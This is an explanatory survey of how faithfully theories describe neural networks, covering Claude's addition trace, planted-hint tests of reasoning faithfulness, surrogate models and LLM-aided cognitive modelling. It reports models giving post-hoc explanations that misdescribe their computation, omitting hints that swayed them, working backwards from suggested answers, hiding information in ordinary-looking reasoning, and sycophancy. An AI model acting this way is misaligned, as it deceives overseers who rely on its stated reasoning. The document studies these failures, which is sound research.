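Many cognitive theories fail the causal-mechanistic condition. A rational analysis explains behaviour by the task it serves, as one might explain the heart by saying it exists to pump blood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also exclude propositional interpretability, David Chalmers's proposal to describe AI systems by their beliefs and similar attitudes. They say such work may well be useful, and they only want to distinguish between kinds of explanation. A theory of a network's beliefs could still meet the condition if it came with the kind of mapping Kaplan and Craver require.

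### How Claude added 36 and 59

Scientists can ask a language model how it reached an answer, which they cannot do with most systems they study. The reply usually describes steps, rules and reasons, so it reads like a small cognitive theory of the model. In at least one case, researchers have compared such a reply with a trace of the model's computation.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made up of components called features. Each feature responds to something a person can often name, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers then mapped which features influenced which others on this problem, and found roughly the following.

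1. Some features respond to the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9. Others respond to the numbers' approximate sizes.
2. On one path, the features for size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates another for a total near 92.
3. On a parallel path, a feature that works like an entry in an addition table responds to the last digits 6 and 9. It activates a feature for a total ending in 5.
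4. Together, the two paths favour 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers also asked the model for the sum in one word, and then how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. But when they traced the answer "95" in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

The reply doesn't match the trace, although a teacher would accept it and its method gives the right total for any two numbers. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights until its answers were right. The model explains addition as Jacovi and Goldberg's text generator would, except that the generator is now in the same network as the process it describes.

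Interventions supported the trace, though not perfectly. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the answer became 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 and kept the approximate total. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, for 6 plus 6, but it gave 91. The 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 plus 9 also carries a 1. The path that estimates a total near 92 is better evidence against the model's account, because the school method doesn't involve estimating. The readable substitute only approximates the network, so the trace can't rule out some carrying elsewhere.

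Claude gave that explanation after it had answered. Reasoning that a model writes before answering is different, because those tokens become part of the text from which it computes the answer. The Anthropic researchers traced examples of this too, and found the same model's reasoning faithful on one problem and unfaithful on another. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed that it did work from the square root of 64. In the second, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it cannot compute that cosine directly. According to the prompt, somebody had worked out the problem by hand and got 4, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote 0.8 for the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to arrive at the new one, while in the square-root problem the model still computed 8.

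### Tests with planted hints

Tracing a computation takes a lot of work, so most researchers use a simpler test. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. The model's rate is the percentage of switches for which it does. If a model switches on 40 questions and mentions the hint on 10 of them, its rate is 25%.

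The design of the test affects how informative the rate is. *CRoS* (2026) uses only hints that point to wrong answers and only questions that the model gets right without a hint, so the model's ordinary mistakes are less likely to look like effects of the hint. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer by chance.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge. When a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of faithfulness.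 When reinforcement learning (training by reward) made a model rely on hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds, for a total of 41,832 runs. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also depended on the kind of hint. Models mentioned sycophancy hints, such as somebody else's opinion of the answer, 53.9% of the time.

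These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used different cues from Chen and colleagues and got 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with Chen and colleagues' 39%. Comparing models within one test is more informative. In Chua and Evans's test, a DeepSeek model without special training in reasoning described the cue's influence only 7% of the time, compared with R1's 59%.

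Young also searched for keywords and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning text but only 28.6% of their final answers. He concludes that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. But a final answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning, so a keyword count can't distinguish suppression from brevity.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on standard questions. One sign is that a model argues for the same answer to two questions that contradict each other. Models trained to reason did better, but were still not entirely faithful. A correct answer is also little evidence of faithful reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) used a graded measure of unfaithfulness and found no consistently clear link with whether the answer was right.

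All the hint tests compare one piece of a model's output with another. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a remark by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests measure the consistency of outputs rather than the model's internal functioning. A model may mention the hint and still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning. It may also leave out the hint but describe part of its reasoning accurately, for example if the hint led it to consider option B and the written steps then did confirm B. A rate of 25% therefore doesn't mean that the model made up the other 75% of its reasoning.

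### When a model needs its written reasoning

A good reply to the hint tests is that they test for influences a model has no need to write down. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) contrasts two routes from prompt to answer. The relevant information can pass through the written reasoning or bypass it. Copying a hinted letter is about the most direct way to bypass it.

By contrast, if a long calculation needs more successive steps than the network's layers can carry out for one token, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Sydney Von Arx (2025) for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. The square-root example fits this pattern, as does work by Lanham and colleagues (2023), who cut Claude models' written reasoning short or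 inserted mistakes into it. According to Young, the effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task.

This makes written reasoning useful evidence on hard problems, but a model can depend on its text without using it as a reader would expect. Roger and Greenblatt, whom Young also cites, showed that models can encode hidden information in reasoning that looks ordinary to people. Some of the text may also have no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes a finding by Boppana and colleagues (2026) that models often keep generating text long after their answer is fixed.

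The more demanding test is to change one stated result and see whether the answer changes as the written reasoning implies. Suppose a model writes that 36 × 7 is 252 and then adds 100 to get 352. If a researcher changes 252 to 262, the model should reach 362. If it still gives 352, it may have ignored the written result or corrected the mistake, so the researcher would also have to read what it wrote next.

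### What faithfulness requires of a cognitive theory

A cognitive theory is faithful to a network, for a specified range of inputs and level of detail, if the network goes through the states the theory describes and those states produce its output. Anyone who claims this also has to name a test that the theory could fail. How faithful the theory is then depends on how closely it matches the network in that test, and on how many of the inputs.

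For Claude's account of its addition, the range might be all sums of two two-digit numbers, and the level of detail might be the ones digit, the carried 1 and the tens digit, wherever they are in the network. If the account is faithful, some activations should correspond to the carried 1 in 36 + 59, and removing that 1 should change the answer from 95 to 85. If no activations behave like that, the account is unfaithful at this level, even if it predicts every sum correctly. Someone could instead make the weaker claim that Claude adds the two numbers, which is probably true but leaves out carrying.

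## Simpler models extracted from a network

Researchers can take a theory of a network from psychology or from the network's descriptions of itself. They can also train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the network, and derive a theory from the surrogate.

### Making and scoring a surrogate

To make a surrogate, a researcher runs the network on many inputs and trains a readable model, such as a decision tree or a weighted sum, to reproduce the outputs. The surrogate learns from the network's outputs, right or wrong, so a good surrogate for a network that misclassifies sarcasm will misclassify it too. Researchers usually score a surrogate by the percentage of new inputs on which it agrees with the network.

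A surrogate that matches a large network on every kind of input is usually too large to read. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, gets round this by matching the network only near one input. For a network *f* and an input *x*, it looks for the surrogate *g* with the lowest value of

*L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*)

The first term, *L*, measures how far *g*'s outputs are from *f*'s on altered copies of *x*. The function πₓ gives more weight to the copies most like *x*. The second term, Ω, penalizes complexity, for example by adding a fixed amount for each word that *g* uses.

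Suppose a network estimates the probability that a film review is positive, and the review is "not bad". LIME makes altered copies of the review by deleting words, then runs the network on each copy. The outputs below are invented. The last two columns give the best-fitting surrogate that uses one word and the best-fitting surrogate that uses both.

| Text | Network | Importance | Surrogate with "not" only | Surrogate with both words |
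|---|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.80 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| not | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| (empty) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

*L* is the sum of the squared differences between surrogate and network, each multiplied by its importance. It is 0.11 for the surrogate with "not" only and 0.09 for the one with both words. With a penalty of 0.05 per word, the totals are 0.16 and 0.19, so the surrogate with "not" only is chosen and "bad" seems not to matter. With a penalty of 0.01, the totals are 0.12 and 0.11, so the surrogate with both words is chosen, and in it "bad" adds 0.2 to the probability, although the network is the same. Both surrogates assume linearity, so neither captures that "bad" lowers the probability on its own and raises it after "not".

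### Rules, automata and formulas

Researchers have extracted readable models from networks since at least the early 1990s. Much of the early work was on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a vector as a memory of earlier symbols. In 1996, Christian Omlin and Lee Giles described a way to turn such a network into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each symbol. They divided the possible memory vectors into regions, treated each region as a state, and recorded which region followed which.

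If a network has learned to accept strings with an even number of 1s, its memory vectors may fall into two groups, one for even counts and one for odd. An automaton extracted from it would then have two states. Each 1 switches the automaton to the other state, and each 0 leaves it where it is. This theory is very short, and it describes the network's activations as well as its outputs, because each state corresponds to a group of memory vectors. But if the vectors vary smoothly and the researcher imposed the boundaries between groups, the method can produce states that the network doesn't have.

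Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav (2018) proposed an automaton, searched for a string on which it disagreed with the network, and used that string to correct the automaton. Searching for disagreements is a harder test than counting agreements on typical inputs. Others have extracted decision trees and if-then rules. Symbolic regression searches for a formula by altering candidates and keeping those that fit best, and researchers have tried it on networks that predict orbits.

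### Rudin's objection

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explanations "must be wrong," where an explanation is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. If a surrogate always agreed with the network, it could replace the network. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong about the network in one case out of ten, and a judge who relies on it to decide whether to grant bail can't tell whether the current case is one of those.

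One reply is that idealised models explain things in every science without being exactly right. The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum, 2π√(*L*/*g*), where *L* here is the length and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, assumes a small swing. The period it gives is about 0.2% too low for a swing of 10 degrees to each side and about 15% too low for 90 degrees, but the formula still explains why a longer pendulum swings more slowly.

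That reply is right about idealisation in general, but physicists know how the pendulum formula's error grows with the angle, so they know when to stop using it. A surrogate that agrees with a network 90% of the time deserves the same trust only if its user knows where it disagrees. LIME doesn't provide this information, because the function πₓ determines which inputs count when fitting the surrogate but doesn't show how far the surrogate remains accurate.

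Rudin's other objection is that a surrogate may use different information from the original even if the two agree almost everywhere. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same dependence. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear, and that it may well depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Because of those correlations, a surrogate could predict the program's output fairly accurately from race even if the program never used race.

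She suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, but she prefers to avoid the problem by using readable models from the start. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. Readable models are a good solution for bail decisions, but nobody has a readable program that can do what a language model does.

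### Familiar and unfamiliar brackets

Researchers can measure how far the agreement between a simplified model and the original network extends. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models, simplified part of each one, and compared the simplified version with the original on familiar and unfamiliar data.

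The first task was matching brackets. After "( [ {", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "}", followed later by "]" and ")". The depth is the number of brackets still open, which is three here. Friedman and colleagues used 20 types of bracket and trained the models on 200,000 sequences with depths of up to 10. They then tested them on patterns of opening and closing that had appeared in training, on new patterns, and on deeper sequences, with depths of up to 20.

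The models had two layers and used vectors of 32 numbers. They seemed to have learned something close to a human-written algorithm for this task. The first layer computes the depth at each position, and attention in the second layer uses the depth to find the most recent open bracket. The original models were perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on greater depths.

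Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. The first kept only the directions in which the vectors varied most. The second sorted the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster, much as earlier researchers had done with recurrent networks. The third made the layer attend only to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading its attention.

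With the vectors reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, and clustering also did worse on unfamiliar data. A researcher who tested only familiar patterns would have concluded that four dimensions were enough to explain the original model, and would have expected the original to handle new patterns worse than it did.

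The third simplification matched the original on new patterns but had the opposite fault on greater depths, where it did slightly better than the original. The original sometimes gave its highest attention to the right bracket and still got the answer wrong because it also attended to other brackets, which the simplified version ignored. A cognitive theory can easily go wrong in the same way, by describing a rule that the network follows only roughly and so predicting success where the network fails.

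The reduced vectors failed because they mostly preserved coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even. This may be enough on easy sequences, but it can't distinguish a depth of 7 from 9. The original model used finer differences, which the simplification removed first because they accounted for less of the variation in the vectors. Including unfamiliar data when fitting the simplification might help, but it could still remove important features that don't vary much.

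Friedman and colleagues then trained larger, four-layer models to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement on Java did not clearly drop with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. The worst cases involved repeating a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component that appears to do this copying reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the unfamiliar languages.

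They point to a similar problem in neuroscience. Researchers long studied the retina by showing it simple bars and grids, but some of its neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background. No experiment with those patterns could have revealed this.

These models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time, leaving the rest intact. A cognitive theory usually replaces the whole network, so it can be wrong in more ways.

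### Centaur and the two products

Centaur, the language model trained on 160 psychology experiments, complicates matters because it itself imitates people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by adding 0.15% more parameters to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and training the new parameters on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people.

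Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. They scored each model by the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the person did, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and specialised cognitive models 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur predicted better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment. It also predicted better when the researchers changed the story in one task from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a gambling task.

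Centaur can't be read like a cognitive model, but Binz and colleagues used its predictions to improve one that can. In the experiment they chose, people saw two products, each with a positive or negative rating from four experts, and picked one. Some experts were more reliable than others. The original study had considered three strategies, all of which give each product a weighted sum of its positive ratings. The weights for the four experts are:

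- weighted-additive: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6
- equal weighting: 1, 1, 1, 1
- take-the-best: 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125

Under take-the-best, each expert's weight is larger than all the later weights combined, so the best expert who rates the products differently always determines which product has the higher weighted sum. A noise parameter, β, sets how reliably people choose that product.

Binz and colleagues first gave the data to DeepSeek-R1 and asked for an explanation. One explanation it generated was that people count the positive ratings and turn to the best expert only to break a tie. The researchers wrote this rule as a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is 2*k* − 2 ln *P*, where *k* is the number of fitted parameters and *P* is the probability the model assigns to all the data. A lower AIC is better, and each extra parameter adds two points. The new rule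 explained people's choices better than the three original strategies, but its AIC was 181.7, against 72.5 for Centaur.

The gap meant that people's choices could be predicted better than the rule could predict them. Binz and colleagues looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was largest. In each, the person had picked the product that had fewer positive ratings but was liked by a more reliable expert. People apparently considered the experts' reliability even when the number of positive ratings wasn't tied. So the researchers replaced the switch between strategies with a blend, giving take-the-best a share σ and equal weighting a share 1 − σ. The AIC fell to 71.7.

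For example, suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable experts like product B.

1. Equal weighting gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. If β is 3, the rule based on counting gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%.
2. Take-the-best gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.375.
3. If σ is 0.8, the blend gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7.
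4. With β still at 3, the probability of A is now 1/(1 + e^(−0.9)), or about 71%.

The resulting formula is readable and fits human behavior about as well as a 70-billion-parameter network. However, Binz and colleagues used the same group of people to find where the earlier model fell short and to evaluate the revised one. AIC penalizes the extra parameter but does not correct for choosing the formula after looking at the data, so a new group would provide a better test.

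### NeuroCogMap and DisCo

Binz and colleagues used only Centaur's predictions. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) also used activations. They took features like those in the trace of Claude's addition, grouped the ones that responded to similar inputs into "parcels", and labelled each parcel with a function, such as retrieving facts about countries. They chose 270 parcels for Google's Gemma2-2B, the smallest of their three models.

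They then used the parcels to improve a theory of how people perform the two-step task. In the spaceship version, a person picks one of two ships and looks for treasure on the planet it flies to. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other ship's. Suppose a ship flies to the other ship's planet and the person finds treasure there. Someone who repeats whatever choice led to treasure will pick the same ship again, while someone who plans will pick the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet. According to the classical theory, people mix the two strategies.

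Sun and colleagues identified people whose choices a language model fitted better than the classical theory did. They gave an AI agent these choices and a summary of the parcels associated with the better fit. The agent proposed new strategies, and another agent turned them into code. In the resulting theory, the balance between planning and repeating can change with uncertainty, and past choices and missed turns also have effects. For comparison, the same agents worked from the choices alone. On new data from two other experiments, the theory based on parcels had lower AICs (262.45 and 465.95) than the one based on choices alone (268.73 and 473.53), so the internal information seems to have helped, though only a little. A stricter comparison would give the agents labels from the wrong parcels, to test whether any list of psychological terms would have prompted better ideas.

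*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) presents DisCo, a system in which Qwen2.5-32B writes 200 candidate theories as short programs. DisCo fits each one to people's choices and has Qwen improve on the best. It scores the theories with BIC, which is like AIC except that the penalty for each parameter depends on the amount of data. The table gives the scores from both 2026 studies, along with Centaur's. Scores are comparable only within a row.

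| System | What people did | Score | Starting theory | New theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Chose between rated products | AIC | 181.7 | 71.7 |
| NeuroCogMap | Two-step task, 206 people | AIC | 268.77 | 262.45 |
| NeuroCogMap | Two-step task, 100 people | AIC | 478.29 | 465.95 |
| DisCo | Two-step task | BIC | 255.22 | 221.32 |
| DisCo | Learned which of three options paid best | BIC | 76.06 | 74.49 |
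| DisCo | Recognised words seen earlier | BIC | 61.81 | 56.03 |

DisCo also checks whether a candidate is a legitimate theory. It rejects programs that behave randomly, use information from the future, or look up the choice they are supposed to predict. It also removes parameters that duplicate each other. When Kwon and colleagues turned off both safeguards in one version of the two-step search, the average BIC improved from 221 to 158, but 17.8% of the accepted programs behaved randomly and 2.5% used the choice itself. The scores also varied far more from run to run. Some of the best scores may therefore have come from programs that were not legitimate theories.

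In the standard theory of the task with three options, people learn at different speeds from good and bad outcomes. In DisCo's best theory, they learn from both at the same speed but gradually forget the value of options they haven't picked. This theory predicts that when the best option changes, people will be slower to find the new one the longer they have ignored it. An experiment could test that prediction, which makes it more useful than the theory's small advantage in BIC.

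### Whether the theory is about the network or the people

In every row of the table, the researchers scored the new theory against people's choices, so these are theories of people, even though a network helped produce them. DisCo is the clearest case, because Qwen is only the search tool and nobody is trying to explain it. The researchers used Centaur to gauge how predictable people are. The blended formula has nearly the same AIC as Centaur, but two models can fit people equally well and still differ from each other.

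When predictions are simply right or wrong, a theory and a network that each predict 90 of 100 choices correctly might be wrong on different ones and agree on only 80. If each predicts 70 correctly, they might agree on only 40. The same limits apply when someone starts with a theory that matches the network and hopes it also matches people. A close match carries over only partly, and only for outputs on the tested inputs.

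The same isn't true of the steps. Four experts can rate a product in 16 ways, so there are 256 possible pairs of products. Even if people do blend two strategies, a network could learn to predict their choices by storing, for each of the 256 pairs, the share of people who picked the first product. It would fit people very well without blending anything, but it couldn't predict their choices if a fifth expert were added. Centaur's success with new stories and a third gambling option suggests that it does more than look up stored shares, but not that it blends the two strategies.

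Binz and colleagues do have evidence about Centaur's activations, which predicted brain scans of people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did. For scans of people reading sentences, the improvement was very small and not statistically significant in any single layer. As in the dispute over vision, predicting neural activity doesn't show that the network and the brain go through the same steps.

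*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes the idea that Centaur's success in reproducing human behaviour indicates a deeper match with the mechanisms of human cognition. It also argues that anyone who evaluates a fine-tuned model has to examine its training data carefully. Centaur was trained on people's choices in the same kinds of experiment it is tested on, so successful training should lead it to imitate those choices well, whatever its internal mechanisms.

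How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models as cognitive science theories*, argued that prediction is more important than explanation, and that a model whose performance matches people's can be used to predict them. A year later, they and two colleagues put more weight on explanation, arguing in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) that a good fit to behaviour is insufficient on its own. They credit Centaur's breadth, since a fit across many related experiments is less likely to be an accident. They mainly recommend comparing models that differ in design or training, to find out which features a model needs to behave like people.

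Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a plausible reason for it, and explaining it. A language model that predicts a choice and writes a persuasive reason for it has done only the first two. To claim the third, researchers must specify what they are explaining, such as a strategy or what a person pays attention to, and find evidence that would rule out a merely plausible reason. They could track people's eye movements to test a claim about attention, but to test a claim about strategy they need situations in which similar strategies predict different choices.

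By this standard, DeepSeek-R1's suggestion about counting and ties was a useful hypothesis. The ten choices that led to the blend could test it because the two strategies recommended different products, and the hypothesis failed. This counts in favour of the method, whether or not Centaur is a good model of the mind.

Wang also notes that a model's written reasoning could accurately describe the model's own computation but not the reasoning of the person whose choice it predicts. Conversely, the blend might be an excellent account of how people choose products but a poor account of Centaur. Testing this would require fitting σ to Centaur's own answers, including its answers to unfamiliar problems, and then looking for activations that track the number of positive ratings and the best expert's opinion. Other researchers have taken the first step with language models, using a theory of human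 politeness.

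## A model of human politeness fitted to language models

People often say vague or untrue things to be polite. If a friend bakes a bad cake and asks how it was, "It was terrible" is honest and "It was amazing" is kind, but many people would say something like "It wasn't amazing". *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler et al., 2020) explains such choices as a compromise between three goals: to inform the listener, make them feel good, and make a good impression.

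Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted this theory to language models in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*. They used only the models' answers, not their activations, to obtain five numbers for each model that describe how it trades honesty against kindness.

### From a literal listener to a polite speaker

The theory belongs to the Rational Speech Act framework, in which speakers choose words by predicting how a listener will interpret them. It builds its model of a polite speaker in four steps.

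1. A literal listener takes words at face value. Suppose people accept "not amazing" as true of a one-star cake with a probability of 0.9, and of cakes with two to five stars with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. These add up to 3, so a literal listener who hears "not amazing" gives one star a probability of 0.9/3, or 30%.
2. A simple speaker predicts what the literal listener will conclude, and weighs information against kindness. The weight on information is φ (phi), which runs from 0 for a speaker who only wants to please to 1 for a speaker who only wants to inform.
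3. A pragmatic listener knows that speakers differ in this way, and works out both the cake's rating and the speaker's φ. "Amazing" could mean a good cake or a kind speaker. "Terrible" almost certainly means a bad cake and a blunt speaker.
4. A polite speaker predicts what the pragmatic listener will conclude, including what the listener will think of the speaker.

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes an earlier version that has only the goals of informing and pleasing. The fourth step adds the goal of making a good impression. For a cake that deserves *s* stars, the polite speaker gives each phrase *u* the total utility

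*U*(*u*) = ωᵢ · ln *P*(*s* | *u*) + ωₛ · E(*s* | *u*) + ωₚ · ln *P*(φ | *u*)

The probabilities are those the pragmatic listener assigns. The first term is informational utility, which is highest when the listener guesses the true rating. The second is social utility, the number of stars the listener expects after hearing the phrase. The third is presentational utility, which is high when the listener infers the intended φ, which describes how honest or kind the speaker wants to seem. The three weights, written ω (omega), add up to 1 and describe how much each goal counts in the speaker's choice.

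Each utility is then multiplied by a number α, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities, as it does with a language model's token scores. If α is 0, the speaker chooses at random, and the higher α is, the more reliably the speaker picks the phrase with the highest utility.

### What to say about a one-star cake

The numbers below are invented, and cover only three phrases. The speaker wants to seem equally honest and kind, so φ is 0.5.

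| Phrase | Listener's probability of one star | Stars the listener expects | Listener's probability that φ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| not amazing | 0.35 | 2.1 | 0.50 |
| amazing | 0.05 | 4.2 | 0.20 |

If the weights are 0.4 for informing, 0.2 for pleasing and 0.4 for making an impression, the utility of "not amazing" is 0.4 × ln 0.35 + 0.2 × 2.1 + 0.4 × ln 0.5, or about −0.28. "Terrible" gets −0.77 and "amazing" −1.00. With α at 3, the speaker says "not amazing" 75% of the time. Other weights give very different choices:

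| Weights (inform, please, impress) | terrible | not amazing | amazing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 17% | 75% | 8% |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 77% | 23% | under 1% |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | under 1% | 2% | 98% |

"Not amazing" scores highest in the first row because it makes the speaker seem balanced, even though it is neither the most informative phrase nor the kindest. Yoon and colleagues found that people who were trying to be both honest and kind did use more indirect phrases for bad work. The full theory also predicted people's choices better than versions that left out one or two of the goals.

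### The experiment on language models

Murthy and colleagues gave language models the same 13 scenarios that the human participants had read. In each one, someone who has made something, such as a cake or a poem, asks for the speaker's opinion of it, and the prompt gives the speaker's true opinion as one to five stars. The model picks what the speaker would say from eight phrases: "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing" and their negations. The researchers also asked each model separate yes-or-no questions about whether each phrase is true of each rating. The literal listener in the fitted theory therefore uses the language model's word meanings rather than people's.

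The researchers then used Bayes' rule to find the values of φ, α and the weights that made a model's answers most probable. They treated all values as equally likely at the start.

One set of tests covered commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each with no reasoning, a low reasoning budget and a medium one. φ, which ranges from 0 to 1, was higher with reasoning than without, by 0.228 for the low budget and 0.211 for the medium one. In the theory's terms, models that reason choose phrases that make the speaker seem more honest.

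Reasoning may not be the cause, however, because the model without reasoning in each family was a different model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of 2.5, and ChatGPT-4o instead of o4-mini. Other differences in training could also have raised φ. The low and medium reasoning budgets used the same model, so comparing them isolates the amount of reasoning, and φ did not differ significantly between them.

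The researchers also used the prompt to change the models' goals. Models told to give accurate feedback rather than make someone feel good had a higher φ and a high informational weight. The opposite instruction lowered both and raised the presentational weight, while an instruction to do both gave a more balanced φ. The same instructions affect people much less. Human φ was 0.49 for people trying to be informative, 0.37 for those trying to be kind and 0.36 for those trying to be both. The weights are harder to compare because the human study used a four-point scale rather than a five-point one. Social utility covers a wider range on a five-point scale, so the same weight has more influence.

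The numbers moved in the right direction, which is reassuring, but almost any theory with a setting for honesty and kindness would pass this test. A model told to flatter will pick "amazing" more often, and a researcher could see that from the raw answers.

The researchers also made a more specific prediction about sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of truth. They expected a sycophantic model to have a low φ, a high presentational weight, and low informational and social weights. Such a model would choose phrases that make it seem kind, giving little weight to informing the listener or making them feel good. They found this pattern in all three families when the prompt told the model to make someone feel good, and the sharpest change came between no reasoning and a low reasoning budget. Since the prompt asked for flattery, this doesn't show that the pattern identifies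 sycophancy in a model that hasn't been told to flatter. The researchers suggest testing it on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

### Changes during training

Murthy and colleagues tracked how the politeness model's fitted parameters changed during preference training, which teaches a language model to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer. They used two smaller models with public weights, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained each with every combination of two datasets and two methods, making eight combinations in all. The first dataset, UltraFeedback, contains AI-generated ratings that reward truthfulness and following instructions. The second, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, contains human judgements that emphasise helpfulness and harmlessness. The two methods were DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, and PPO, which learns from scores that a separate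 reward model gives to new answers.

The largest shifts came in the first quarter of this training. UltraFeedback led to a higher informational weight and HH-RLHF led to a higher social weight, as one would expect from their contents. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method. Qwen kept a higher informational weight and a lower presentational weight than Llama throughout. With PPO, φ ended near 0.7 in all four cases, but with DPO it came close to 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama.

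These are the study's most useful results because developers could act on them. For example, a developer who wants a franker model would know to check the starting model before collecting more feedback. However, the study used only two starting models, and every model first had ordinary training on the preferred answers, which may have reduced later differences. The reward model had also been trained on parts of both datasets, so PPO was not a fully separate test of either dataset.

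### What the held-out test leaves open

To check the fit, the researchers estimated the parameters from 80% of the commercial models' answers, then used them to predict the rest. The mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. The square roots, 0.17 and 0.24, roughly indicate the typical error in a phrase's predicted probability.

The fitted values clearly predict better than random ones. But both sets of predictions came from the same theory, with the same three goals and the same literal meanings, so the comparison can't show that the theory is right about the goals. It also can't show that the fitting procedure finds the correct weights. Psychologists have a standard check for each problem, but the study reports neither.

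Researchers check the weights through parameter recovery, fitting the theory to simulated choices whose true parameters they know. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses* sets out four steps: fit the theory to real responses, use the fitted parameters to simulate new responses, fit the theory to the simulated responses, and compare the two sets of parameters. If the two sets differ widely, the parameters fitted to the real responses are not reliable.

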